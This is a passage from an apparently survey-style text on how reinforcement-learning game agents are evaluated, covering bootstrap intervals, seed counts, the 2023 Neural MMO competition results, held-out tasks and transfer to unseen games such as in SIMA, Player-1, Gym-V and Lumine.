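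One reversal came from how a team picked its scores. The paper that introduced CURL, another of the five algorithms, reported the best of ten evaluations during training, which favours lucky results, and CURL seemed to beat DER. When Agarwal and colleagues applied the same scoring to DER, it scored far above CURL's published result.

### The stratified bootstrap

Few teams can afford 100 runs, so Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting an interval that reflects the uncertainty in the runs a team does have. Their method is the stratified bootstrap:

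1. Train N times on each of M tasks and normalise the scores.
2. For each task separately, draw N scores at random from its N scores, putting each one back before the next draw. A task with scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 might give 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2.
3. Compute the IQM, or another statistic, from all the drawn scores.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. Agarwal and colleagues used 50,000 repetitions.
5. Sort the results and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the ends of a 95% interval.

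"Stratified" means that every task contributes N scores to every draw, so no draw contains too many easy games. Computing an interval for the difference between two agents is a better way to compare them than checking whether their separate intervals overlap.

Agarwal and colleagues tested the method against 200 runs of DER. With ten runs per task, the 95% intervals contained the true value about as often as they should, but with three runs they were too narrow. With one run, every resample contains the same scores, so the interval has no width. Resampling the tasks instead measures how much the result depends on the choice of games, and gives much wider intervals.

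A generalist also breaks the method's assumption that scores on different games vary independently. Specialists for Pong and Breakout are trained separately, so it makes sense to draw their runs separately. A generalist gets all its scores from the same training run, and a good start may raise many of them together. Five runs per game on 26 games require 130 training runs for specialists but only five for a generalist. It would be safer to resample a generalist's runs whole, keeping all 26 scores from each run together.

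### Test episodes: the top two in the 2023 competition

A trained network's score depends partly on chance, both in the episodes used to test it and in the training run that produced it. Running more test episodes reduces only the variation that comes from testing.

The 2023 Neural MMO competition is a good example of the first kind. According to Choe and colleagues' report on it, the top two entries completed 25.21% and 24.88% of their tasks. In the final evaluation, nine entries controlled 14 agents each in the same episodes. There were nine rounds of 200 episodes, so each entry had 9 × 200 × 14 = 25,200 trials, or 400 for each of the 63 tasks. If every trial were independent, the standard error of a completion rate p over n trials would be

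√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.25 × 0.75/25,200) ≈ 0.0027

or 0.27 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two such rates is √2 times as large, about 0.39 points. The actual gap was 0.33 points, less than one standard error. Two equally good entries would differ by at least that much about two times in five. The organisers ran an extended evaluation and declared a tie.

The true error for each entry is probably larger, because the trials weren't independent. An entry's 14 agents shared a map and a set of opponents, so a map with little water near the start could make many of them fail together. If the correlation between the results of two such agents is ρ, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 13ρ. Even a correlation of 0.1 would raise the standard error from 0.27 to 0.41 points. (Differences in difficulty between tasks work slightly the other way if every task gets the same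 number of trials.)

The gap between the two entries is harder to judge because they also shared episodes. A poor map may lower both scores and leave the gap unchanged, but if one entry's agents kill the other's, one score rises while the other falls, and the gap changes. The organisers could account for both effects by computing the difference between the entries in each of the 1,800 episodes and basing the standard error on those differences.

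These doubts don't apply to the larger gaps. The third entry completed 12.56%, more than 12 points behind the winners. The order of the fourth and fifth entries, at 10.61% and 10.07%, is less certain. The gap between them is twice its standard error if the trials are independent, but with a modest correlation between trials, chance could explain it.

### Training seeds: what stands behind the Meta MMO ratings

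The competition ranked particular networks, so the main concern was chance differences between test episodes. A claim about a method also has to hold for other networks trained in the same way. The organisers got some evidence on this when they retrained the top five entries from scratch. Four kept their ranks and matched or exceeded their original performance. Mori's did not quite reproduce, which the organisers attributed to unstable results across seeds. Mori had recommended searching for good seeds as a practical way to raise a score, while admitting that this doesn't improve the method.

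If training seeds have a standard deviation of σ<sub>train</sub> and single test trials one of σ<sub>test</sub>, the average over N trained networks with E trials each has a standard error of

√(σ<sub>train</sub>²/N + σ<sub>test</sub>²/(NE))

Suppose σ<sub>train</sub> is 3 percentage points and the completion rate is 25%, which makes σ<sub>test</sub> about 43 points. Testing one network 25,200 times gives a standard error of 3.0 points, nearly all of it from training. Testing five networks 5,040 times each takes the same total number of trials but gives a standard error of 1.4 points.

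This matters for the minigame experiment, where the generalist did better than the specialists in six of eight comparisons. Choe and colleagues used five training seeds for their training curves, which plot measures such as how long agents survive during training. But each evaluation used only one specialist network and one generalist network per stage of training. It compared four specialist checkpoints, saved after 25, 50, 75 and 100 million steps, with four generalist checkpoints, saved after 100, 200, 300 and 400 million. The evaluation used ten random seeds, with 200 episodes for each, but those seeds varied the test games, not the training.

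So the 2,000 episodes per minigame can show fairly reliably which of these networks is stronger, but not whether a newly trained generalist would beat a newly trained specialist. The six wins are also not independent, because two came from the full-configuration generalist and four from the mini one, and a lucky training run could have raised a generalist's scores in several games at once. The five-seed curves don't answer the question either, because they record agents playing mostly against copies of themselves, and an agent may survive longer simply because its opponents are weak.

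The ratings show that a single network can learn several minigames and compete with specialists, since one example is enough to show that this is possible. It is still unclear whether training a generalist usually produces a better player than training specialists.

The number of runs needed to answer such a question depends on the size of the difference, Δ. For a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the standard formula gives about 15.7σ<sub>train</sub>²/Δ² runs for each method. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning for models after their main training, measured a standard deviation of about 5 points between seeds. It therefore recommends 16 runs per method to support a claimed gain of 5 points, 44 for 3 points and 99 for 2 points. With that much variation, establishing a difference of 0.33 points between two training methods would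 take about 3,600 runs of each.

Detecting large differences takes far fewer seeds. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for agents that must obey safety limits, used 20 seeds on eight environments. The 95% interval averaged ±90% of the mean with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. Three seeds were not enough to establish how the methods ranked. The main results used ten seeds, which still left a margin of about 30% on the hardest tasks.

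### Fewer games, more runs

Testing on fewer games would free computing time for more seeds. Aitchison and colleagues looked for a small set of Atari games that predicts an agent's median score over all 57. They collected published results for 62 algorithms and took logarithms of the normalised scores so that very high scores wouldn't dominate. They fitted a linear regression for every eligible set of five games and kept the set whose regression had the lowest error on algorithms left out of the fit.

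The winning set, Atari-5, consists of Battle Zone, Double Dunk, Name This Game, Phoenix and Q\*bert. Its estimates are typically within about 10% of the true median. Using ten games reduces the error to about 7%, while using Name This Game alone raises it to 27%. The seven games in the original DQN paper give an error of 39%, which is worse than that single game, so the choice of games matters more than their number.

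An error of 10% is small next to the gap between Rainbow (median 227%) and Agent57 (1,975%), but it is too large to reliably rank agents with similar medians. The specialist IQN has a true median of 237%, ahead of Rainbow, but the Atari-5 estimates of 215% for IQN and 225% for Rainbow reverse their order. Aitchison and colleagues also prove that no subset can detect every improvement, since an agent may improve only on a game outside the subset. If the weights are never negative, though, an agent that does at least as well as another on every game can't receive a lower score.

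Atari-5 saves a lot of training for specialists, but much less for generalists. With specialists, 55 training runs cover its five games with 11 seeds each, while 57 runs cover the full suite with only one. A specialist's score on Phoenix doesn't depend on which other games are in the suite, but a generalist trained on five games faces less interference, and has fewer chances of transfer, than one trained on 57. Researchers still have to train a generalist on all 57 games to estimate how it would do on the full suite, so Atari-5 shortens only the testing. The Atari-5 regression may also be less accurate for an agent whose games interfere with one another in unusual ways.

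### Practice in 2025 and 2026

The recommended statistics are now common. *CIG* (2026), which presents an exploration method, uses five seeds and describes the IQM with stratified bootstrap intervals as the "community accepted way" to report results. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a result from one seed "an anecdote". *SACHI* reports the mean, median, IQM and optimality gap for its teams of agents, all with 95% bootstrap intervals. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) uses the IQM for Atari games with altered rules, after averaging the variants of each game so that games with many variants don't count for more.

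Papers can use the same label for different calculations. *XQCfD* (2026) reports the IQM over ten seeds with intervals from the 10th to the 90th percentile, which are 80% intervals and typically about two-thirds as wide as 95% ones. *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) takes the IQM over the seeds of a single task, which drops the worst quarter of the runs. A method that failed completely in one run out of five could therefore look fully reliable.

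In *SUN* (2026), for example, one version of the exploration method ranked second by IQM but fifth by median on one measure, because it collapsed on some seeds of the two hardest mazes and the IQM trimmed those runs. A different version ranked first under all four aggregate statistics, so the disagreement affected only the lower ranks.

Other papers still use older statistics. *RL-IF* (2026) reports standard errors over at least three seeds, and *Adaptive Ensemble Aggregation for Actor-Critics* (2025) reports standard deviations over ten. Better statistics also can't recover data that earlier teams never published. *ReBRAC-v2* (2026) gives no intervals for some of its competitors because it had only their average score on each task, not the results for each seed. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) uses the IQM and the optimality gap but finds that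 which algorithm appears best still depends on the choice of data and the amount of tuning.

Large generalists are the hardest to evaluate in this way because each training run takes so much compute. For example, the IQM of 126% for Lee and colleagues' 41-game agent comes from a single run, with no estimate of how much the score might vary between runs.

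## What scores show about unseen tasks in a familiar game

More training runs make a score more precise, but the score measures performance only on the tasks in the test. In several of the suites discussed so far, the agent trains on those same tasks. An Atari-57 generalist is tested on the same 57 games it trained on, and only two of DMLab-30's levels have held-out versions. An agent can do well on such a suite partly by learning things that are useful nowhere else, such as the route through one fixed map.

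A test set in a familiar game can be new in four ways.

| What is new | Example | What stays familiar |
|---|---|---|
| Level | A Neural MMO map the agent has never seen | Goals, rules and opponents |
| Goal | Reaching level 10 in fishing, after practice on other goals | Rules and controls |
| Opponents | Agents trained by another team | Goals and rules |
| Rules | Space Invaders with shields that move | Controls and most of the screen |

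The usual measure of how well learning carries over is the generalisation gap:

gap = average score on training tasks − average score on held-out tasks

The gap between an agent's scores on training levels and new levels means little without the scores themselves. In Jia and colleagues' experiments on the game BigFish, plain PPO scored 24.6 on training levels and 24.3 on new ones, a gap of 0.3. The agent that also learned from specialists scored 31.1 and 30.0, a gap of 1.1. It played new levels much better than plain PPO despite its wider gap. An agent that has learned nothing also has a gap of about zero. Interpreting the gap also requires assuming that the training and test tasks are equally hard.

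### The 2023 Neural MMO competition

Suárez and colleagues built the task system of Neural MMO 2.0 to test agents on unseen goals, maps and opponents. A competition at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2023 used the system and attracted more than 200 participants. Choe and colleagues write that each agent received a task at the start of an episode and had to pursue it on an unfamiliar map.

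Each task consists of a short function and its arguments. For example, a function might check an agent's skill level, with "fishing" and "10" as its arguments. A language model converts this code into a list of numbers, the task vector, which the agent receives as an input. Tasks that differ only in their arguments get similar vectors, so an agent that has practised reaching a low fishing level should receive a familiar input when the target is level 10. Tasks that use different functions get very different vectors. The agent can be small because the language model doesn't choose its actions. The organisers' baseline had 3.9 million weights, about a million of them in the layer that processes the task vector.

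The baseline's training curriculum had 1,297 tasks, and easy ones such as eating and drinking came up more often than the rest. The 63 test tasks were mostly hard. Choe and colleagues explain that practising a hard task directly may teach an agent nothing. For example, an agent that can't yet obtain the items it needs will never equip a high-level one, so it never earns the reward.

Participants could change the network, the learning algorithm and the rewards, but could use at most the equivalent of eight hours on an A100 (a data-centre GPU) with 12 processor cores. The rules also banned large searches for good settings. When the organisers retrained the top five entries for eight hours each, the runs covered 15 to 22 million agent steps. Twenty-two million steps is about 17,000 per training task, or 17 full-length episodes for one character. The Meta MMO generalists trained for 400 million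 steps.

The organisers tested the entries in two stages. In the first, a single entry controlled all 128 characters on the map. In the second, the nine best entries shared each map and controlled 14 characters apiece. The table gives the percentage of test tasks completed.

| Entry | Among its own copies | Among other teams' agents |
|---|---|---|
| Takeru | 17.09 | 25.21 |
| Yao Feng | 16.56 | 24.88 |
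| Saidinesh | 10.65 | 12.56 |
| Mori | 8.84 | 10.61 |
| Jimyhzhu | 8.14 | 10.07 |
| Baseline | 5.98 | 6.39 |

The organisers declared Takeru and Yao Feng joint winners.

### What the winners changed

Jianming Gao and Yunkun Li, who entered as Takeru, traced some of the baseline's unstable training to inputs on very different scales, so they rescaled all the continuous inputs to between 0 and 1. This and a few other changes to the inputs and actions produced a significantly better agent under the same training conditions. More elaborate networks did not improve it significantly further. The baseline also ended an episode once fewer than eight characters were left. This saved time but cut off the late stages, when agents might complete hard tasks, so Gao and Li let episodes continue.

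Yao Feng's entry added a memory of earlier observations, which helps because an agent sees only the area around it. It also stopped agents from attacking neutral characters, since those attacks often got the agents killed.

Both winning entries stopped agents from giving away items or gold and turned off a training aid that made some characters more resistant to hunger and thirst. Takeru trained on 1,280 maps and Yao Feng on 1,024, compared with 128 for the baseline. The entries used different rewards. Gao and Li found that a bonus for causing varied events, such as dealing damage or buying items, helped with many tasks. Yao Feng's entry dropped that bonus as not very useful and rewarded health, experience, armour, damage and gold.

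Most of these changes would help an agent with almost any goal, and neither entry changed how the language model described the tasks. The rise from 6% to 25% is therefore good evidence that the agents were more capable, but weaker evidence that they were better at interpreting unfamiliar goals.

An agent might complete some tasks without using its task vector. If it survives for a long time while gathering, fighting and trading, it will meet some goals by accident, which is consistent with the close link between lifespan and completed tasks. Giving each agent another task's vector while still scoring it on its own task would test this. If the completion rate barely fell, the agent would be relying on general competence.

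### How new the test goals were

Choe and colleagues report a 22.3% overlap between the training and test tasks when they compare only the functions, and 2.1% when the arguments must match too. These figures suggest nearly all of the test tasks were new, but it is unclear what total the percentages are shares of. The 2.1% can't be a share of the 63 test tasks, because one task would be 1.6% and two would be 3.2%.

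Both figures make sense as shares of the 1,297 training tasks. If they are, about 289 training tasks used the same function as some test task, and about 27 matched a test task exactly. If each of the 27 matched a different test task, the baseline curriculum would have contained 43% of the test set. This is an inference from the arithmetic, and it would be wrong if, for instance, the percentages weight tasks by how often they came up in training. The organisers could settle the matter by publishing separate completion rates for test tasks with a familiar function and familiar arguments, a familiar function and new arguments, and a new function.

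The published scores cover only the test tasks, so they don't show the generalisation gap, which is the difference between an agent's scores on training and test tasks. Even with training scores, the gap would be hard to interpret. The training tasks included eating and drinking, so an agent could score much higher on them simply because they were easier.

### The same agent in different company

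Takeru completed 17.09% of its tasks in the first stage, where it played among 127 copies of itself, and 25.21% in the second, where it played among other teams' agents. Choe and colleagues explain that strong opponents get in an agent's way, so a strong entry's own copies hinder it. The results across entries support this explanation, since better entries gained more from the change of opponents. The winners' completion rates rose by 48% and 50%, those of the next three by 18% to 24%, and the baseline's by 7%.

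The second stage changed the maps as well as the opponents, using 256 maps instead of four. Gao and Li had noticed large differences in completion rates between maps, so some of the increase may come from easier terrain. Running the first stage again on the 256 maps would separate the two effects.

The winners' lead also depended on the stage. Takeru's completion rate was 2.9 times the baseline's in the first stage and 3.9 times in the second. The entries ranked in the same order in both stages, so the ranking is more trustworthy than any of the percentages. A score of 25% describes how an agent did among eight particular rivals in 2023, and it could fall if they improved.

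### More levels and more variants

Earlier work on new levels supports the winners' choice of more maps. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) introduced CoinRun, a game with program-generated levels. They found that agents overfit to surprisingly large sets of training levels, learning details that didn't help on other levels.

Procgen extended the idea to 16 games. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) trained agents on sets of between 100 and 100,000 levels and tested them on new ones. Every agent trained for 200 million steps, so an agent with 100 levels averaged two million steps per level and one with 10,000 levels averaged 20,000. Agents with few levels overfit strongly in almost every game, and closing the gap between training and test scores took as many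 as 10,000 levels. In many games, adding levels beyond a certain number also raised the score on the training levels. The researchers suggest that a large set includes easier levels that prepare an agent for harder ones.

Another experiment used a fixed sequence of levels, in which the agent moved on only after completing the current one. Agents became competent on the first several levels in most games. When the same agents were tested on levels in random order, they had learned almost nothing that applied more widely. The fixed sequence resembles ordinary Atari training, where an agent keeps meeting nearly the same screens. A high score on the training game therefore can't rule out that an Atari agent only memorises, though this experiment doesn't prove that it does.

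Repeating training on thousands of levels takes a lot of compute, so Procgen's designers recommend 500 levels for routine comparisons. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) reports that strong algorithms such as PPO leave a significant gap between training and unseen levels in all 16 games. The Neural MMO baseline's 128 maps seem few next to Procgen's 500 levels, but the comparison is loose because up to 128 characters explore each map from different places, and neither winning entry's account isolates the effect of the extra maps.

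Many Atari cartridges came with alternative modes and difficulty settings, which can be used to test agents on new rules. Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018), in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, trained DQN on a game's default version and tested it on the variants. They found that learned policies can perform poorly even when the new version is very similar to the old one. They argue that regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting quirks in its training data, makes what DQN learns more useful in other variants.

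Training on several variants also helps. *Investigating Multi-task Pretraining and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* trained agents with the IMPALA algorithm on some variants of a game and tested them on others. With total training held fixed, agents trained on more variants did better on new ones. The advantage could last even after 200 million more frames of training on the new variant, which is as many frames as IMPALA's Atari specialists had in total. Larger networks became essential as the number of variants grew, which is consistent with the results on network size for other generalists.

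### XLand: new games from familiar parts

XLand, a three-dimensional world built by DeepMind, generated goals as well as levels. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) defines a task as a world, a goal for each player and a set of other players. Goals are made of simple conditions, such as holding a purple sphere, being near a yellow pyramid or seeing the opponent. In the tests, a goal could offer up to three alternatives, each with up to three conditions. The agent received its goal as an input and earned one point for every step, out of 900, on which the goal was met.

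For *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), DeepMind excluded every test game from training, even in versions that differed only in the colours of the objects, and tested the agents in new worlds. But the training and test games drew on the same 212 conditions, so a held-out game was a new combination of familiar conditions. Agents in the final generation had practised those conditions extensively, each training for 200 billion steps on 3.4 million tasks, which covered about 700,000 games in 4,000 worlds.

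There were no human scores for so many games, and their maximum scores were unknown. Stooke and colleagues therefore compared agents in four steps:

1. For each goal, find the agent's average return across worlds against the mixture of opponents that is worst for it.
2. Divide this by the best result that any mixture of the available agents can guarantee against such opposition. This reference is the value of a Nash equilibrium, the same idea that underlies Nash averaging.
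3. Arrange the normalised scores from lowest to highest and read off every percentile from 0 to 50.
4. Count one agent as better than another only if it is at least as good at every one of these percentiles and strictly better at one or more.

Suppose a narrow agent scores 1.0 on four of ten games and 0 on the other six, while a broad agent scores 0.2 on all ten. The narrow agent has the higher mean, 0.40 to 0.20. The method still ranks the broad agent higher, because at every percentile up to the 50th the broad agent scores 0.2 and the narrow agent scores 0. The method favours generalists by design, and it leaves two agents unranked when each leads at some of these percentiles.

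The final agent scored 82% at the 10th percentile and 112% at the median, so it reached at least 82% of the reference on about nine games in ten. The reference was the score of the best mixture of other trained agents. A score of 112% means the new agent beat that mixture, but does not show that it played nearly perfectly. It also earned some reward on 95% of the test tasks, which requires only one rewarded step out of 900.

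Stooke and colleagues found that the tasks on which the agent earned no reward were impossible even for people. Most required the agent to make another player hold something or stand on a particular floor. They designed a similar task by hand in which the other player followed the agent, so the agent could have led it to the right place. The agent failed this task too, but learned it with 100 million more training steps, which took about half an hour.

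The 42 hand-designed tasks show more clearly how far the agent's learning carried over beyond its training. In hide and seek, it played both roles well. It had never practised the full game, but it had practised the goal of seeing another player while that player pursued a different goal, so the seeker's role was partly familiar. In another task, it had to reach a higher floor in a world without ramps, a situation that never occurred in training. In a recorded example, it threw objects around until a slab landed against the ledge, then froze the slab in place and used it as a ramp. It failed at tasks that needed several such ramps. It also fell into a chasm it couldn't escape, because none of its training worlds had contained such a trap.

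DeepMind's follow-up, *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), tested agents in new worlds on 1,000 held-out tasks drawn from the same distribution as the training games. It gave agents several attempts at each task and scored only the last, so that they could use what they had discovered in earlier attempts. It also reported scores by percentile, where a score of 0.5 at the 20th percentile means that an agent gets at least 0.5 on 80% of the tasks.

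### Held-out goals in 2026

The range of possible goals has since widened. Pantograph's *A General Goal-Conditioned Minecraft Model* (2026) presents Pan, a network with four billion weights that plays Minecraft and takes a picture as its goal, such as a longer wall or a house with a wooden floor. Pan learned mostly from internet videos. Training uses a later frame of each video as the goal for the earlier part, so every video becomes an example of reaching a goal and no one has to write a reward function. Pan then learned to control the game from a smaller set of recordings that include the players' actions.

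Pantograph reports that Pan can fight, search for particular objects and build structures on request, and that it was not trained specifically on the test goals. This is a weaker condition than XLand's, whose designers could reject any training game that matched a test game. A large collection of videos may well contain walls and floors much like the ones in the goal pictures. Pan's results show that one network can pursue a wide range of goals in Minecraft, but it is harder to establish how new those goals were.

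The kind of variety in training also matters. In Korniak and colleagues' robot study, training with more objects helped with new objects, but training in more scenes hardly did.

### From a sample of tasks to the rest

A held-out score is easiest to interpret when evaluators draw the test tasks at random from the same source as the training tasks. It then estimates how the agent would do on other tasks from that source, and the earlier formula for the standard error of a completion rate also gives the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. For an 80% success rate, the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points with 1,000 tasks and 5 points with 63. New Procgen levels and the 1,000 XLand tasks come close to being sampled this way. The estimate applies only to the sampled source, so it doesn't predict how the agent will do when a world contains an inescapable chasm for the first time.

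The formula doesn't apply to Neural MMO's 63 test tasks, because the designers chose them to cover the game's systems and to be hard. The winners' 25% is a fair measure of performance on those tasks, on new maps and against those opponents, but not of how often the agents would achieve some other goal in Neural MMO. To estimate that, a tester would need to define a wider set of goals, sample from it and report how closely each sampled goal resembles a training task. Results on held-out levels are even weaker evidence of success in a different game, where, as Luo and colleagues point out, the meaning of the actions and the objectives can change along with the appearance.

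The kind of novelty also determines whether specialists can be compared directly with generalists. The comparison is fair for a new level or opponent, because both kinds of agent can play it. But a specialist trained on one fixed goal usually has no input for specifying another, so its failure on a new goal would follow from its design. A more informative comparison would give both agents the same small amount of practice on the new goal and measure how quickly each learns it.

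## What scores show about unseen games

Researchers test agents on unseen games in two ways. In a zero-shot test, the agent plays without any training on the game. In an adaptation test, the agent first trains on some practice or recorded play from the game, and researchers compare it with an agent that got the same training but started from random weights. The tests of Gato and the Multi-Game Decision Transformer on held-out Atari games were adaptation tests. Success in an adaptation test means that training on earlier games made the new one easier to learn, but not that the agent could already play it.

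### Instructions in new worlds

SIMA, an agent from Google DeepMind, follows short written instructions in three-dimensional games, such as "Go to the campfire". It sees only the screen and acts through a keyboard and mouse, so it can start on a new game without a new interface (Abi Raad, Ahuja and colleagues, 2024, *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds*). According to Google DeepMind (2025), it learned over 600 skills. Commercial games don't record whether a player has followed an instruction, so the team used software to read on-screen messages and had people judge recordings.

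The team trained one generalist agent on all the games, a specialist on each game alone, and further agents that each trained on all the games but one. The generalist beat the specialists by an average of 67%. The agents with a game left out of their training did nearly as well on that game, on average, as its specialist.

That result favours generalists more strongly than the results on Atari or DMLab-30 do. But the tasks were short and relied on skills that differ little from game to game, such as walking to an object or opening a menu. Matching a specialist is also easy if the specialist is weak. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) later described the original agent as often brittle in new situations.

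SIMA 2 is a version of Google's Gemini model that learned mainly from human play in three research environments and seven commercial games. The SIMA Team tested it on two games it had not trained on: ASKA, in which the player builds a Viking village, and Minecraft, where it attempted 50 tasks from 15 random starting conditions each. It beat the first SIMA by more than 10% in both games and completed 26 of the 50 Minecraft tasks at least some of the time. ASKA was not a new kind of game for the agent, because it shares gathering, crafting, building and combat with the training games, one of which, Valheim, is also about Viking survival.

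### Broad training on recorded play

*Game-TARS* (2025) describes a model trained on far more games, using more than 500 billion tokens, the small units into which such models divide text, images and actions. It played almost as well as first-time human players in browser-based 3D games it had not trained on. That is a modest standard, but a fair one because the games were new to the people too.

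*NitroGen* (2025) describes a network that takes in the screen and outputs gamepad actions. It learned to imitate players from 40,000 hours of public videos covering more than 1,000 games. In the conference version, Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the network on unseen games and compared it with a network trained from scratch. In the best case, the fine-tuned network's task success rate was 52% higher.

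### From five Mario levels to another Mario game

Shi, Li and colleagues (*Odysseus*, 2026) used reinforcement learning on much less material, the first five levels of Super Mario Land. They started with a vision-language model with eight billion weights and rewarded it for moving Mario forward. Its average progress on those levels rose from 270 units to 1,512, out of a possible 2,316. The table compares that improvement with results from three other tests, all measured against the original model.

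| Test | Average improvement |
|---|---|
| Five training levels, from the start | 459% |
| Five training levels, from hand-picked positions | 32.2% |
| Five held-out levels, from hand-picked positions | 41.5% |
| All 32 levels of Super Mario Bros., from the start | 23.1% |

From hand-picked positions, the agent improved at least as much on held-out levels as on levels it had practised, so moving to new levels of the same game seems to have cost little. (The held-out levels weren't entirely new, because a supervised stage before the reinforcement learning used about 5,000 pictures from all ten levels.)

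The agent's improvement shrank far more when it moved to another game. Starting from the beginning of a level, it got 459% farther than the original model in Super Mario Land, but only 23.1% farther in Super Mario Bros. Some skill carried over, but most of the gain did not.

### Sixteen synthetic games

*Player-1* (Ouyang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces 16 simple games designed to teach controls that many commercial games share: aiming, fighting, driving, navigating and using menus. The software randomises colours, camera angles, layouts and control sensitivity so that an agent can't rely on one version. Two vision-language models first imitated 16.4 hours of human play from 172 games, then trained on all 16 synthetic games with reinforcement learning. Training rescaled each game's errors separately, much as PopArt does.

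On 300 Minecraft tasks, the smaller model initially succeeded in 9.2% of attempts, rising to 10.5% after imitation learning (95% interval 8.7% to 12.5%) and 38.3% after reinforcement learning (35.1% to 41.6%). The two intervals are far apart, but they reflect variation between tasks, not between training runs.

Most of the gain came from combat, where success rose from 12.5% to 52.3%. Harvesting success rose only from 6.6% to 10.4%, below the 13.9% achieved by an earlier agent, GameScaling. The averages imply twice as many combat tasks as harvesting tasks. If the two categories counted equally, the final score would be about 31% instead of 38.3%.

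Results elsewhere were mixed. On ten maps from ViZDoom, a first-person shooting environment, the smaller model's overall score rose from 0.44 to 0.69, but its score for mobile combat fell from 0.53 to 0.30. On GameWorld, a set of 170 tasks in 34 browser games, its success rate rose from 13.1% to 15.9%. The gain is 14 successes in 510 attempts, about 1.2 standard errors if the attempts are independent, so chance could explain it.

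Ouyang and colleagues also varied the number of training games while holding the number of episodes at 25,600. On a 100-task subset of the Minecraft test, the model scored 17.7% before reinforcement learning, 39.3% after practice on two games and 51.7% after practice on all 16. Variety helped, though practice on two games produced nearly two thirds of the gain. The human recordings also mattered, since reinforcement learning without them reached only 16.7%.

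Those recordings included Minecraft, so the agent had trained on the game even though the team held it out of reinforcement learning. The agent also played Watch Dogs 2, which was in neither the recordings nor reinforcement learning, but the study gives no success rate for it. The recordings did include Grand Theft Auto V, in which players also walk and drive around a city.

### Limited transfer in Gym-V

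In *Gym-V*, Meng, Du and colleagues (2026) found much less transfer. They trained a vision-language model on one of four games and tested it on all four. In FrozenLake the player crosses a grid without falling into holes, in 2048 it slides and merges numbered tiles, in Minesweeper it uncovers safe squares, and in Sokoban it pushes boxes onto targets. The table shows how many points each kind of training added to the untrained model's score, with all scores multiplied by 100.

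| Trained on | FrozenLake | 2048 | Minesweeper | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | +97.4 | −2.7 | +6.5 | +8.6 |
| 2048 | +25.7 | +6.0 | +3.7 | +7.0 |
| Minesweeper | +45.0 | +1.0 | +41.3 | +9.6 |
| Sokoban | +35.4 | +0.9 | +5.1 | +26.3 |

Training on the test game always helped most. FrozenLake was the only game where training on a different game raised the score by more than ten points. Training on FrozenLake made the model worse at 2048. Meng and colleagues suggest that the model learned from FrozenLake to make cautious local moves, which are wrong for 2048 because each move there rearranges the whole board.

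Even the gains may not reflect much skill at the games. The untrained model scored only 0.3 on FrozenLake, and its Sokoban score rose by 7 to 10 points whichever other game it practised. Practice on any game might have taught it to answer with valid moves in the required format. Comparing its scores with those from random legal play would show how much of the gain this explains.

The same team trained models on six categories of single-step visual puzzles. Training on geometry lowered scores in three other categories, by up to 3.4 points. To rank the categories as training material, Meng and colleagues add up the gains that each produced, which puts "cognition" (mental rotation and pattern completion) first with 33.1 points. But each sum includes the category's gain on its own puzzles. Without those gains, algorithmic puzzles lead with 27.8 points, cognition drops to fifth with 16.4, and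 geometry is still last. The second ranking is a little unfair to cognition, because most kinds of training helped most on cognition puzzles, and only the other categories get credit for those gains.

These findings contradict the Player-1 results less directly than they may seem to, because each model in the four-game experiment had practised only one game and was therefore a specialist. The experiment shows that skill at one game often fails to carry over to others, but it didn't test how a model trained on three of the games would do on the fourth.

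### Whole storylines

The agent in *Lumine* (2025) trained in Genshin Impact, an open-world adventure game. Without further training, it completed 100-minute missions in Wuthering Waves and a five-hour chapter of Honkai: Star Rail. Its successor in *Lumine 2* (Zou, 2026) learned from over 10,000 hours of play in 134 games. It finished the main storyline of Cyberpunk 2077 in 23.7 hours and that of Marvel's Spider-Man 2 in about 23 hours. It also completed the story of Phantom Liberty, an unseen expansion to Cyberpunk 2077, and made hours of progress in unseen games, including Honkai: Star Rail and Phantom Blade Zero.

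Finishing a storyline takes many hours of real-time decisions, so it is strong evidence of competence. But Phantom Liberty has the same controls and basic rules as the game it extends, so it is closer to a set of new levels than to a new game. The completely unseen games are a better test of transfer, but the agent was reported only to make progress in them, not to finish them.

According to *Open AI Agent Lumine 2 Beats Cyberpunk 2077 in 23.7 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), 14 of the 35 test games were unseen, and the published material gives no success rates or retry counts for individual games. Without those figures, it is unclear whether the agent usually finishes Phantom Liberty or finished it once after several failures.

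Zou reports that the agent's recurring failures involve memory and learning during play, and that controlling the keyboard and mouse is no longer the main difficulty. The agent keeps a detailed record of the last 24 seconds and a longer one covering several minutes, so it could forget a rule it discovered an hour earlier. This is likely to matter most in unfamiliar games, where the agent has more rules to discover.

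### What a pretrained model already knows

Many of these agents started as general-purpose models trained on large amounts of text and images from the internet. That material includes game guides, discussions and screenshots, so an agent may have learned something about a game, such as what a Minecraft furnace is for, even if that game was absent from its game training.

Pretraining can have a large effect. The smaller of Ouyang and colleagues' two models succeeded on 10.4% of GameWorld attempts before it had any game training, which was better than six of the seven existing game-playing and computer-use agents in the comparison. Shi and colleagues found that a network trained from scratch needed about twice as much practice as a pretrained model to reach a similar level on part of Super Mario Land. But before the supervised stage, the pretrained model sometimes couldn't tell Mario from his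 enemies.

Researchers have several ways to control for this knowledge:

- **Comparing the model with itself before game training.** The studies of Odysseus and Player-1 both did this. Prior knowledge can't account for the whole of the final score's lead over the starting score, though it may have made the training more effective.
- **Choosing a recent game.** The SIMA Team picked ASKA partly because it came out in June 2024, and Minecraft for the opposite reason, to see how far Gemini's existing knowledge would help. A recent game stops being a good control once later models have read about it.
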